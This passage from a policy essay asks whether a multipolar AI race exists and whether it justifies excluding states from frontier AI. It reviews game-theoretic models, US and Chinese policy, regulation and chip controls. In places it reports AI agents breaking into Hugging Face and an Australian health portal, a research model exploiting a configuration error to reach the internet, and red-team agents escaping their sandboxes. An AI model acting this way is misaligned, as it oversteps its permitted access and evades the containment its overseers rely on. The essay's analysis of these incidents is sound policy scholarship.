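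Doubling the uncertainty to 0.2 lowers the two thresholds for equal rivals from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 2.2, because sprinting then improves a state's chances less. Reducing the winner's advantage to 0.7 instead lowers them to 0.8 and 5.9. States may therefore stop racing because they fear a catastrophe more, expect less from victory, or doubt that anyone can win soon.

When the winner's advantage is 1, victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat is worth 0, so a cost of 1.6 makes a catastrophe worth −1.6. Anyone who thinks human extinction is far worse than coming second will set the cost much higher. But a government that considers domination by its rival as bad as extinction will set the cost at 0, and in this model it races.

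Katzke and Futerman's states see domination the same way, yet often hold back. The results differ because "restraint" means different things in the two papers. In *The Manhattan Trap*, it means that nobody builds superintelligence. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, the contest continues more safely after a pause, so one of two equal rivals still has to lose. A state that fears defeat would prefer a lasting halt to such a pause, but the model does not include that option.

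The 15% is also less reliable than it looks. Roussel and colleagues derive it from surveys in which AI researchers estimated the chance of very bad outcomes from advanced AI, but in the model it should represent how much danger racing adds compared with pausing. If the figure were 5%, equal rivals could agree to pause only if the cost were above 2.9, compared with 1.6 at 15%.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear uncontrolled AI. They point to open letters, American opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the government safety institutes that followed. Much of this evidence shows worry among researchers and the public rather than governments, and signing a declaration is far easier for a government than giving up a lead. Fear of losing the race can grow too. In July 2025, the White House titled its AI action plan *Winning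 the Race*.

### Would the winner dominate?

In all these models, the temptation to race depends on how much better it is to finish first than second. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate everyone else, as advocates of racing often assume. There may be no level of AI that would let a state dominate rivals just below it. A state whose AI was at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29, so it would need a large lead.

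A long lead could be hard to get and keep. Catching up may be easier than advancing the frontier, because followers can learn from the leader's models or steal them. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put the security of AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, where only level 5 would keep out the most capable states. A state about to fall hopelessly behind could also sabotage or bomb its rival's data centres.

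Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that AI might begin to improve itself so fast that a lead of months became overwhelming. But such rapid progress would also make it easier for a state to lose control of its AI, in which case the state would not gain dominance.

Nuclear weapons are a further obstacle. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not make it safe to attack a well-prepared nuclear power. The attacker would have to destroy its enemy's weapons with a plan it could never test in reality, while the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and disconnect its systems from outside networks. This is a good reason for the United States and China to fear each other's AI less, but it gives little reassurance to most excluded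 states, which have no nuclear weapons.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show how their arguments change the game by adjusting the payoffs one step at a time:

| Step | Both hold back | A state races alone | It holds back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Racing is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Winning may not bring dominance | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Cooperation brings benefits | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

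They say racing stops being the dominant strategy at the third step. Even then, racing is never the worse choice, since it does as well as holding back against a rival that holds back and better against one that races. The contest becomes a trust dilemma only at the fourth step, where a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least one-third likely to do so. That step relies on the benefits of cooperation and deterrence, such as joint safety research and agreements that states can verify. Doubts about decisive advantage weaken the case for racing, but on these payoffs they justify restraint only if cooperation is already feasible.

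### The case for inevitability

A commentary published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, places Washington and Beijing in a "suicide region", where both know that the technology is unsafe but each is more afraid that the other will get it first. The commentary concludes that ignoring the risk is rational, because everyone would share the risk but only the winner would get the prize. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, quotes a commentator's claim that there is "no pause button" and then disputes that view.

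But a country does not suffer less in a catastrophe because others suffer too. A country that races while its rival holds back creates a danger that would not otherwise exist, and risks its own survival. The argument for racing is much stronger when the rival is already racing, because much of the danger then exists whatever the country does. Even Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if it is certain its rival will race regardless.

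A state might come close to such certainty if it could not check what its rival was doing. Vaynman and Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its civilian and military uses look alike and are hard to separate, so inspectors who saw enough to confirm compliance would also see military and economic secrets. Katzke and Futerman, applying earlier work by the same two scholars, are more hopeful about superintelligence. A project to build it would need enormous data centres that are hard to hide, and nothing else in the economy would depend on it yet. They grant that monitoring would be harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed far less computing power. An agreement on the largest training runs may therefore be possible where one on AI in general is not.

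Close competition also makes restraint harder, because even a short sprint could decide who wins. Domestic politics make it harder too. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that they treat each state as a single rational actor, whereas a president facing an election may care more about a visible lead than about a catastrophe that would come after their term.

The models may also make restraint look too easy by assuming that both sides see the danger alike. Suppose one country in the RAND example puts the shared cost at 10 and the other puts it at 30. The first will race whatever its rival does. Once the second understands this, it will race too, although it would have preferred mutual restraint. One government that is confident enough in its safety measures, or wants to win badly enough, can therefore start a race the other does not want.

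The models predict a race when rivals are close, can't monitor each other and value the prize above the shared danger. An advocate of the club may fairly cite them for that case. But whether we are in that case depends on beliefs about the prize, the danger and the rival, which nobody can derive from the models. If the contest is a trust dilemma, a race and mutual restraint are both equilibria, and the payoffs alone do not determine which would occur or give a value for *q*, the chance of looser coordination without the club.

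The states can change those beliefs. A government that opens its largest data centres to inspection gives its rival evidence that it is holding back, while announcing that it must win suggests that it isn't. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that racing can be a self-fulfilling prophecy, because a state that starts to race persuades its rival that racing is necessary. So when either of the two leading states predicts a race, whether one happens depends partly on its own policy.

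The excluded states are not players in any of these games. Roussel and colleagues use two players because computing power and talent are so concentrated, and they expect that more contenders would make a pause harder to sustain. That would support limiting the number of contenders, but they have not modelled this effect. In another RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) suggests that accumulating risks such as misuse and proliferation could lead states to cooperate on non-proliferation. States outside such an arrangement might still be worse off, because a result that both players prefer need not be good for anyone else. Premise 1 of the race argument also concerns a race among many states, whereas these models include only two, both of which a club would almost certainly admit.

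## Is there an uncoordinated race today?

If states were already racing, premise 1 of the race argument would need little further defence. But anyone who calls the present an unregulated multipolar race is making four claims: that developers are giving up caution to stay ahead, that many states are competing, that no rules bind them, and that nobody is coordinating. Some of these claims could be true and others false, and some matter more than others to the states a club would exclude.

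### American aims

The US government says it is in an AI race. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson 2026) collects the official statements, although it rejects the idea of a race. Soon after taking office in 2025, President Trump rescinded an order requiring AI companies to report basic safety information. His administration's AI action plan made dominance in a global race its main goal. Vice President Vance warned that if the United States paused to work on safety, Americans could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Chuck Schumer, the Senate's leading Democrat, also warned that a country that fell behind China on AI would fall behind everywhere.

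Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth went furthest when he ordered the armed forces to adopt AI more widely. He said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means that an AI's goals match those of the people it works for. He accepts a less safe system in return for speed, which is very close to the definition of a race.

American chip policy fits this picture less well. Rendall and colleagues think it "far from clear" that the two countries are already racing. They see little of the secrecy and technology control that marked the nuclear arms race. They also note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by letting Nvidia ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government convinced that the first country to build superintelligence would dominate the world would hardly let its main rival buy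 such chips.

The policy has become stricter since their paper appeared in October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the Commerce Department tightened the controls on 16 November and extended them to data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power. China can still buy the H200 with a licence.

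Export controls are weak evidence of a race. A state that slows its rival is competing, but doing so doesn't make it less cautious, and it could spend the extra time on safety. Better evidence is that the US government has removed domestic safety requirements and cited China as the reason.

### Chinese aims

China's aims are less clear. Rendall and colleagues say that it is not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, says that Washington judges AI leadership by computing power, market value and the test scores of its best models, while Beijing judges it by how widely its economy and public services use AI.

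President Xi Jinping's speeches fit that description. According to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), he told a conference in Shanghai in July that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", and offered to help developing nations build their own AI. He later proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS countries, a group that includes Brazil, Russia, India and China. Such proposals would be odd from a leader who thought coming first in AI meant world domination. But they also suit a country that is behind, since sharing models wins users and weakens the front-runner's hold on the market.

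Others see China as a serious competitor in the race. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) report a marked rise in efforts aimed explicitly at superintelligence, including one by the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba's chief executive said in 2025 that AGI was now the company's primary objective, and the company later announced a roadmap to superintelligence. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, considers AI a first-past-the-post contest between the United States and China, with global dominance at stake. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its adversaries.

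This evidence is weaker than it first seems. Alibaba's roadmap shows what one company wants, or what it wants investors to believe, and the Chinese state may have other priorities. Späth's claim is about what the winner would gain, not what Beijing thinks it would gain. An army can use AI to make faster decisions without racing to superintelligence. Even Leopold Aschenbrenner, a prominent advocate of an American sprint, wrote in 2024 of what would happen "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party mobilized for the race to AGI, as Amadori and colleagues record. He expected China to be a formidable competitor, but he was describing a future effort.

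US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build up its own chip industry. A country sprinting to superintelligence would probably buy every good chip it could get, so this suggests that Beijing cares more about not depending on American suppliers than about reaching a particular capability in the next year or two. However, Bessent has an interest in saying that American policy works, and a country could also want its own chips to run a longer race.

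Public evidence shows, at most, that some Chinese companies are aiming for superintelligence. The Chinese government has not visibly made it a national goal, though that could change quickly. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if it comes to believe the United States is racing.

### Company against company

The clearest signs of a race come from the American industry. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open AI models. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI employees had warned managers months earlier that the company was not adequately monitoring its new models during tests. The managers replied that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule.

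If OpenAI set that schedule to keep up with its rivals, it was racing in the sense used here. The report does not establish that motive, and companies rush products out for many reasons, but the competition is close enough to make it likely. According to Arbel and Tokson, AI companies change places on the leaderboards every month, so a company that delays a release for more testing may lose first place to a competitor.

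Most of those competitors are American too. Amadori and colleagues cite four companies as aiming for superintelligence: OpenAI, Meta, Safe Superintelligence (a start-up founded solely for that purpose) and Alibaba, the only Chinese one. On this evidence, the race to general AI is mainly between US companies, and the US government has encouraged it by dropping safety requirements. A manager at OpenAI who cuts a test short is probably thinking about Anthropic or Google at least as much as China.

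Arbel and Tokson use "race" in a different sense and deny that there is one. They argue that AI competition has no finish line and that leads do not last, because knowledge spreads to competitors. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model to work through a problem at length before answering. The company said little about its methods, but competitors could see from the release that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model, R1, four months later.

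Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some leads last. A few countries have stayed ahead in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines for decades, but those leads rest on factories and practical know-how that are hard to copy. An AI that improved itself could also give its owner a lasting lead if each improvement made the next one easier. Arbel and Tokson instead expect diminishing returns, and they expect rivals to catch up once the rivals' own systems begin to improve themselves.

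If Arbel and Tokson are right, winning is worth less than the racers think. Companies could still be racing, though, because a company can cut its safety tests in pursuit of a prize that does not exist. Arbel and Tokson worry most about the damage that race thinking does to safety, and say it may give companies a convenient excuse to neglect safety. Their argument therefore weakens the case for joining a race more than it weakens premise 1.

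A different contest is under way on the battlefield, where the pressure to give up caution is plain. Späth expects armies at war to stop waiting for a person to approve each strike, because waiting slows them down and enemy jamming can cut the link to the operator. Ukraine insists that its drones attack only after a person has confirmed the target, but Arbel and Tokson say that both Ukraine and Russia already use drones that can destroy targets without explicit permission. However, drone software is far from frontier AI, so a club that kept other states from building the most capable systems would have little effect on this contest.

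### How many contenders are there?

Only the United States and China are competing at the frontier. Späth finds bottlenecks and near-monopolies at every layer of the AI stack, which runs from chips and energy to data, talent and finished models. He concludes that no state besides these two can realistically secure independent access to the whole stack, however much it spends. The others are in a separate contest, choosing whom to depend on and on what terms. Späth thinks they can still get AI that is good enough for most strategic purposes, because open models have tended to come close to the frontier within months.

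He also says that most states misunderstand their position and pursue a frontier they cannot reach, which means that many more states want to compete than are able to. The 2020 survey of AGI programmes counted teams that wanted to build AGI, so it is weak evidence of how many had the means.

China appears to be close behind the United States in models, as the four months between o1 and R1 suggest, but Bessent puts it "probably many years behind" in chips. China's closeness in models depends partly on American work. Arbel and Tokson report that Anthropic has documented large campaigns of distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of another model. DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies drew on more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Distillation helps a follower stay close behind, but it is much less useful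 for overtaking, because the follower needs a better model to copy.

"Multipolar" is therefore the weakest part of the description, and it is the part that concerns the excluded states. A race between American companies, with Chinese companies close behind, may be a good reason to restrain those companies and their governments. It is no obvious reason to bar Brazil or Indonesia from developing frontier AI, since neither is in the race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams far behind the leaders add no danger.

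Advocates of a club could answer that they want to keep new contenders from appearing. That aim is reasonable, but it depends on a forecast about how AI capability will spread, and today's race does not establish that forecast.

### Which rules bind developers?

"Unregulated" is false if it means that no law applies to developers. Some of the main measures are binding and others are voluntary:

| Measure | Status | What it covers |
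|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding; the European Commission has had powers to enforce its rules on general-purpose models since August 2026 | Models that companies offer in the EU |
| California's frontier AI law | Binding since January 2026 | Safety plans and incident reports from the largest developers |
| Chinese rules on generative AI | Binding | AI services for the Chinese public |
| US export controls | Binding | Who may obtain advanced chips |
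| White House accord of 29 September 2026 | Voluntary | Internal controls and outside audits |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Voluntary; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind plan to launch it by early 2027 | Industry standards, including how to report incidents |

General law applies as well. Görgen reports that a legal advocacy organization has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under California's anti-hacking law. The US government can also intervene directly, as it did with Anthropic's models in June 2026.

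The voluntary measures are much weaker. Under the White House accord, companies are to set up controls during training, appoint a team to prevent their models from breaking into other systems, and hire an outside auditor. The auditor reports to a committee, which Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said would be each company's own board. Görgen, a critic of the accord, points out that no public authority receives the reports or can punish anyone. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that broke the agreement but did not name any.

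OpenAI's conduct shows why that is a problem. According to Görgen, the company learned in August that one of its agents had broken into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. It told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox. Days later, it published a list of incidents and its own protocol for reporting them, but the list omitted the Australian case.

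The measures in the table require or encourage a minimum of care, which should prevent some of the worst corner-cutting, but none of them limits how fast a company may develop more capable AI. Developers therefore face almost no regulation of their speed, which is a serious gap if Gan is right that a common rule on pace would do far more for safety than compulsory safety spending.

### Coordination since September 2026

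Leading developers have begun to talk openly about slowing down. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which calls for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that companies needed to pace the frontier. Anthropic had already paused some of its higher-risk training for several weeks that summer.

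OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company used the pause to test its defences with teams of AI agents. Some of the agents escaped their restricted environments and reached the live internet, and OpenAI then fixed the weaknesses they had found. It resumed training on 1 October and, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, now bars internet access while training frontier models.

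OpenAI's pause is evidence against the view that the race has no restraint, since in such a race no leading company would have stopped while its rivals continued. But the pause lasted only 11 days, about a tenth of the time DeepSeek took to respond to o1. OpenAI also acted alone, after a frightening incident, and decided for itself when to resume. The pause shows that a developer will give up a little speed when the danger is obvious, but not whether it would give up its lead.

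The US and Chinese governments have also agreed to discuss AI. In September, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two countries would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, and that the White House expected it to meet by November. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). They had also agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents.

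Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new chip restrictions. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should never carry out major military actions without human involvement. The Chinese account was vaguer. The state news agency Xinhua said Xi had told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). VOA reports that no written statement from the talks mentions the agreement. By late November, neither government had explained how the agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

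During the same visit, Trump told other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it. Bessent also said that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He saw no conflict between this and the military understanding, because two rivals can both want a human to approve a major attack. He is right, and an incident channel is also compatible with rivalry, because it helps each side avoid mistaking an accident for an attack. However, neither measure requires anyone to develop AI more slowly, and neither side has accepted inspections.

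Coordination among other states is broader but even further removed from frontier AI. Turbov and his colleagues analysed 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies, including the African Union, NATO and the G20. They found the bodies converging on priorities such as data protection, accountability for automated decisions and help for workers, though they had expected rivalry between the great powers to have split them. Turbov sees this convergence as a foundation for cooperation that does not depend on a grand bargain. It may be useful, especially because excluded states helped to build it, but an agreement on explaining automated decisions does not stop two companies from cutting their safety tests.

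So the leading states coordinate with each other on some things, and so do the leading companies, but neither group yet coordinates on the pace of development. In the autumn of 2026, they were still deciding whether to discuss it.

### From today's contest to a future one

The evidence to the end of November 2026 points to a rivalry between two leading states, in which a handful of mostly American companies show signs of racing under light rules and with a little coordination. This is less dramatic than an "unregulated multipolar race", but it is still dangerous because most of the mechanisms that make competition unsafe can operate with only two close rivals.

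However, American export controls already limit who can build frontier AI. They are part of the regime, so this description doesn't show what the world would look like without a club. If the controls are the main reason so few states are competing, removing them could bring the multipolar race that advocates fear. Späth's account suggests that few new contenders would appear, since chips are far from the only thing most states lack. But China might narrow the United States' lead, and close rivals have the strongest incentive to cut corners.

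The race will also change as AI improves. In Abraham and colleagues' repeated game, restraint becomes harder to sustain as AGI approaches, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms hold back once the danger is great enough. The events of 2026 give the second model some support, since OpenAI's September pause and the US-China dialogue both came after the Hugging Face attack. That order does not prove that the attack led to either, and a few alarming months are too little evidence to show which tendency will prevail.

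The best argument for expecting a multipolar race is that AI is getting cheaper. Rendall and colleagues think that better algorithms will probably let developers build superintelligence with widely available hardware in the long run. If so, the number of contenders today is a poor guide to the future. But the leaders could use the same advances to move further ahead, so latecomers might reach a dangerous level of capability without competing for first place. That would be a proliferation problem, which may well justify some controls, but not a race in which many states give up caution to stay ahead of one another.

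An advocate can fairly say that a club is meant for those later conditions, and that it would be foolish to wait for a full multipolar race before acting. But Premise 1 is about what would happen without the regime, so the advocate has to defend a forecast, and the excluded states may answer with their own. They can point out that the two leading states agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel within a single year, without barring anyone from anything.

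Whether exclusion seems justified can depend on what we assume would happen without the club, even when nobody disputes what the club would do. In the earlier example, an excluded state's prospects scored 20 under a race and 40 under the club. Suppose a partly restrained rivalry like today's would score 35. If that rivalry continued without the club, the club would be worth 5 points to the excluded state instead of 20. If the rivalry became somewhat safer and its score rose to 45, the club would leave that state 5 points worse off.

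## Did the leading states create the race they cite?

When a government cites a race as its reason for keeping others out of frontier AI, it matters where that race came from. The leading states might have started it, sped it up, made people believe in it, or failed to stop it, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

| Claim about the leading states | What its supporters need to show |
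|---|---|
| They started the race | Developers would not have given up caution to stay ahead if these governments had acted differently |
| They sped it up | Developers were already competing, and government policy made them move faster or take less care |
| They made people believe in it | Officials, or people they listened to, spread the idea of a race further than the evidence warranted |
| They failed to stop it | The governments had a workable way to restrain developers and did not use it |

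### From Beijing's plan to "Winning the Race"

In July 2017, China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* says Americans began to fear losing an AI race that year. *AGI*, a talk on racing and cooperation (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2019), quotes the plan's goal of building "China's first-mover advantage" beside Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. But the plan also called for laws and ethical norms on AI by 2025, and it did not tell developers to cut corners. Two months before the plan was published, a program from Google's DeepMind had shocked Beijing by beating the world's best Go player at a match in China.

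Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. In 2021, the commission warned that the United States would probably lose its lead to China within a decade if it did not act, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*. It asked for five times as much Pentagon spending on AI and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment.

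The Biden administration imposed broad controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022. It tightened them in October 2023 and December 2024, and in early 2025 it added licence requirements for many other countries. The official reasons were mostly military, but officials also spoke openly about staying ahead. Three weeks before the first controls, National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan said that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, rather than aim to stay only a couple of generations ahead, as it had before. Zero Shot Press' *The Geopolitical Chessboard* quotes Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo as saying of China in 2023, "No way are we gonna let them catch up."

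In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The recommendation was not binding, but the White House used similar language in its AI action plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, which called it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race" (quoted in *Against racing to AGI*). At the launch, President Trump promised to do "whatever it takes to lead the world in artificial intelligence", according to The Nation (2026).

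In April 2025, the Trump administration required export licences even for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules. But by December, it was prepared to let the much more powerful H200 into China. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, argued that America would win if the world ran on American technology. According to *The Real AI Race* in Foreign Affairs, he also cited the need to win the race in May 2025 as a reason to sell advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. American officials have therefore used the race to justify both withholding chips and selling them. The administration tightened its controls on China again in November 2026.

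### Who spread the story?

The most detailed account of how Washington came to believe in the race is *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), a study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. Liu presented its argument in Transformer, an online publication about AI that Hashim edits. The study uses newspaper advertisements, company submissions to the government, congressional testimony, political donations, officials' careers and interviews with China specialists to compare what people said about China with what they were asking for at the time.

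| Who | What they said | What they wanted or gained |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman of OpenAI, 2017 | China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Asked for billions in government funding |
| Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, 2018 | Restricting facial recognition would put America behind China | Wanted lighter regulation |
| Palantir and Scale AI, military suppliers | America had to dominate military AI | Won contracts worth up to $10 billion and $249 million |
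| Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, 2024 | The survival of the free world was at stake | Founded an investment fund, now said to manage over $1.5 billion |
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic | China could overtake America economically and militarily | Wanted tighter chip controls |
| Nvidia | America wins by sharing its technology with the world | Wanted looser chip controls |

Altman's claim is the most damaging example. According to a *New Yorker* report that Liu cites, he made it to US intelligence officials, one of whom later concluded that it "was just being used as a sales pitch". OpenAI has kept using the argument. In its 2025 submission on the AI action plan, it mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked the rivalry to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

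However, people can profit from a claim they sincerely believe, and some of those in the table probably do. The study also cannot show what the government would have done if nobody had lobbied it. Amodei and Nvidia both appealed to competition with China but wanted opposite policies on chips, so the appeal alone cannot explain which policy won.

Silicon Valley also seems to have had less to do with the 2022 controls than the article's title suggests. Liu cites a *WIRED* report that traces the controls largely to a few officials with links to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank. One of them, Jason Matheny, had researched existential risk at Oxford. Open Philanthropy funded the think tank and is also Transformer's main funder, as Liu discloses. These officials may have feared AGI more than they wanted to help any company.

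Senior Biden officials also feared that China would win in AI. Amadori and colleagues quote Axios reporters, who wrote in January 2025 that the most senior officials had been "unusually blunt in private" about their main aim of keeping China from winning. This is good evidence that the government believed in a race. It is less clear that the belief came from lobbying, since these officials could also draw on China's 2017 plan and their own intelligence.

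The lobbying did not always work, either. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that California's 2024 AI safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but he gave other reasons, and California adopted a different frontier AI law the following year. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters said the country needed the ban to avoid losing to China, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

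Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. He argues that the US-China race for global dominance is largely a fiction, because a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he says that people and organizations linked to the United States have created and promoted the story almost entirely by themselves. Rendall and colleagues liken this to earlier cases in which groups with privileged information exaggerated a foreign threat they stood to gain from.

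Much of this literature depends on one scholar. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the lobbying study, and Rendall and colleagues and Amadori and colleagues both rely on his essay. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* gives some separate support, reporting that since the mid-2010s people with an interest in the industry have used the arms-race idea most, chiefly to resist regulation. A review of writing on the "AI cold war" by He and Heeks found that the idea also comes from officials and commentators who treat AI as a matter of national security. Critics covered in the review say that the story exaggerates China's abilities and serves technology companies and defence contractors.

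A false estimate can lead to a real arms build-up, as the "missile gap" of the late 1950s did. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, US intelligence forecast that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, added to the fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages, and John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. By September 1961, US intelligence had used satellite photographs to lower its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the United States was clearly ahead. It still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union greatly enlarged its own force during the 1960s. Many Americans had sincerely believed in the gap, and the Soviet government was partly to blame for their mistake.

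Belief in an AI race could similarly create one. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, warned that talk of a race might encourage developers to cut corners on safety. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, describes how this could happen through a "Regulation Sacrifice", in which governments drop safety rules because they think extra speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk. If two governments reason like this, each can cite the other's deregulation as grounds for its own, even if neither was cutting corners to begin with.

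Abiri also argues that a country that drops its AI rules gives up lasting protection for a brief lead, since the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. His claim that good regulation need not slow innovation is less well supported because, as he acknowledges, much of the research behind it concerns environmental rules.

Only half of Abiri's prediction has come true so far. The US government dropped its reporting requirement and told federal officials to remove obstacles to AI development, citing competition with China. Abiri thinks the same logic operates in China, but China has kept its binding rules on generative AI. America's talk of a race has changed its own policy, but there is little evidence that it has made China less careful. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the US action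 plan came out. According to Liu, a Chinese participant told a meeting there that the plan's opening line about a race for global dominance made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. That effect is plausible, but one participant's remark is weak evidence for it.

### Two readings of the chip controls

Governments can also provoke one another without exaggerating anything. In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe, and the other responds. A state that builds tanks because it fears invasion gives its neighbour a reason to build tanks too, since the neighbour cannot be sure what the first state's tanks are for.

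In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis described two opposite ways of misjudging a rival. In a spiral, both sides mainly want security, but each takes the other's precautions as proof of hostility, and threats make matters worse. The standard example is the outbreak of the First World War. In a deterrence failure, one side does want to expand and takes the other's restraint for weakness, as Hitler did after Britain and France gave way at Munich in 1938. Firmness would help against an expansionist rival but is the wrong response to a frightened one, so a government has to judge which it faces, usually without being able to check.

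In a 1978 article, Jervis added that the security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and states can't tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. AI chips meet the second condition because the same data centre can use them to run a hospital's software or help design weapons.

On the spiral reading, the chip controls frightened a country that wanted security and development. The US government gave military reasons for them, but its officials also said they would not let China catch up, which must have sounded in Beijing like a plan to hold back the whole Chinese economy. China responded by becoming more secretive and pushing harder for self-sufficiency.

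China began to publish less about its supercomputers before the 2022 chip controls, probably because, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), announcements of new machines had often led to American trade restrictions. In 2022, it stopped submitting machines to the Top500, a public ranking of the world's most powerful supercomputers. The chip controls may then have given owners further reason to hide their machines, especially if they were using smuggled chips. If so, the controls have made it harder for Washington to see how close China is, and for the two countries to verify any agreement on restraint.

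The best data on how Chinese developers responded come from Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*. They counted how often developers "forked" public language-model projects, meaning they copied the code to work on it themselves. Around major US policy decisions, weekly forks per project rose by an average of 0.143 for projects linked to China and 0.012 for projects linked to the United States. The difference was largest around the controls that directly limited access to computing power. After October 2022, Chinese researchers also focused relatively more on methods that need less computing power.

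Jin and colleagues describe this as an association, and other causes could have contributed. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month after the first controls but did not offer it in China, which gave Chinese developers another reason to work on models they could run themselves. Making models more efficient also doesn't mean sacrificing caution, so these results don't show that the controls started a race. Still, the controls may have encouraged Chinese companies to publish more of their models, so a policy meant to keep AI from a rival may have helped to spread it. A developer cannot recall a published model if it turns out to be dangerous.

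On the deterrence reading, China already wanted to lead, and American restraint would have helped it. China set its 2030 goal five years before the chip controls, and Jin and colleagues report that technological self-reliance was already a national priority in its 13th Five-Year Plan (2016 to 2020), so the controls cannot have caused either policy. Kennedy (2025), in *AI Diplomacy in a Divided World*, defends the controls as a response to a Chinese military build-up that draws on civilian technology. On this view, selling China the best chips would equip a rival's army.

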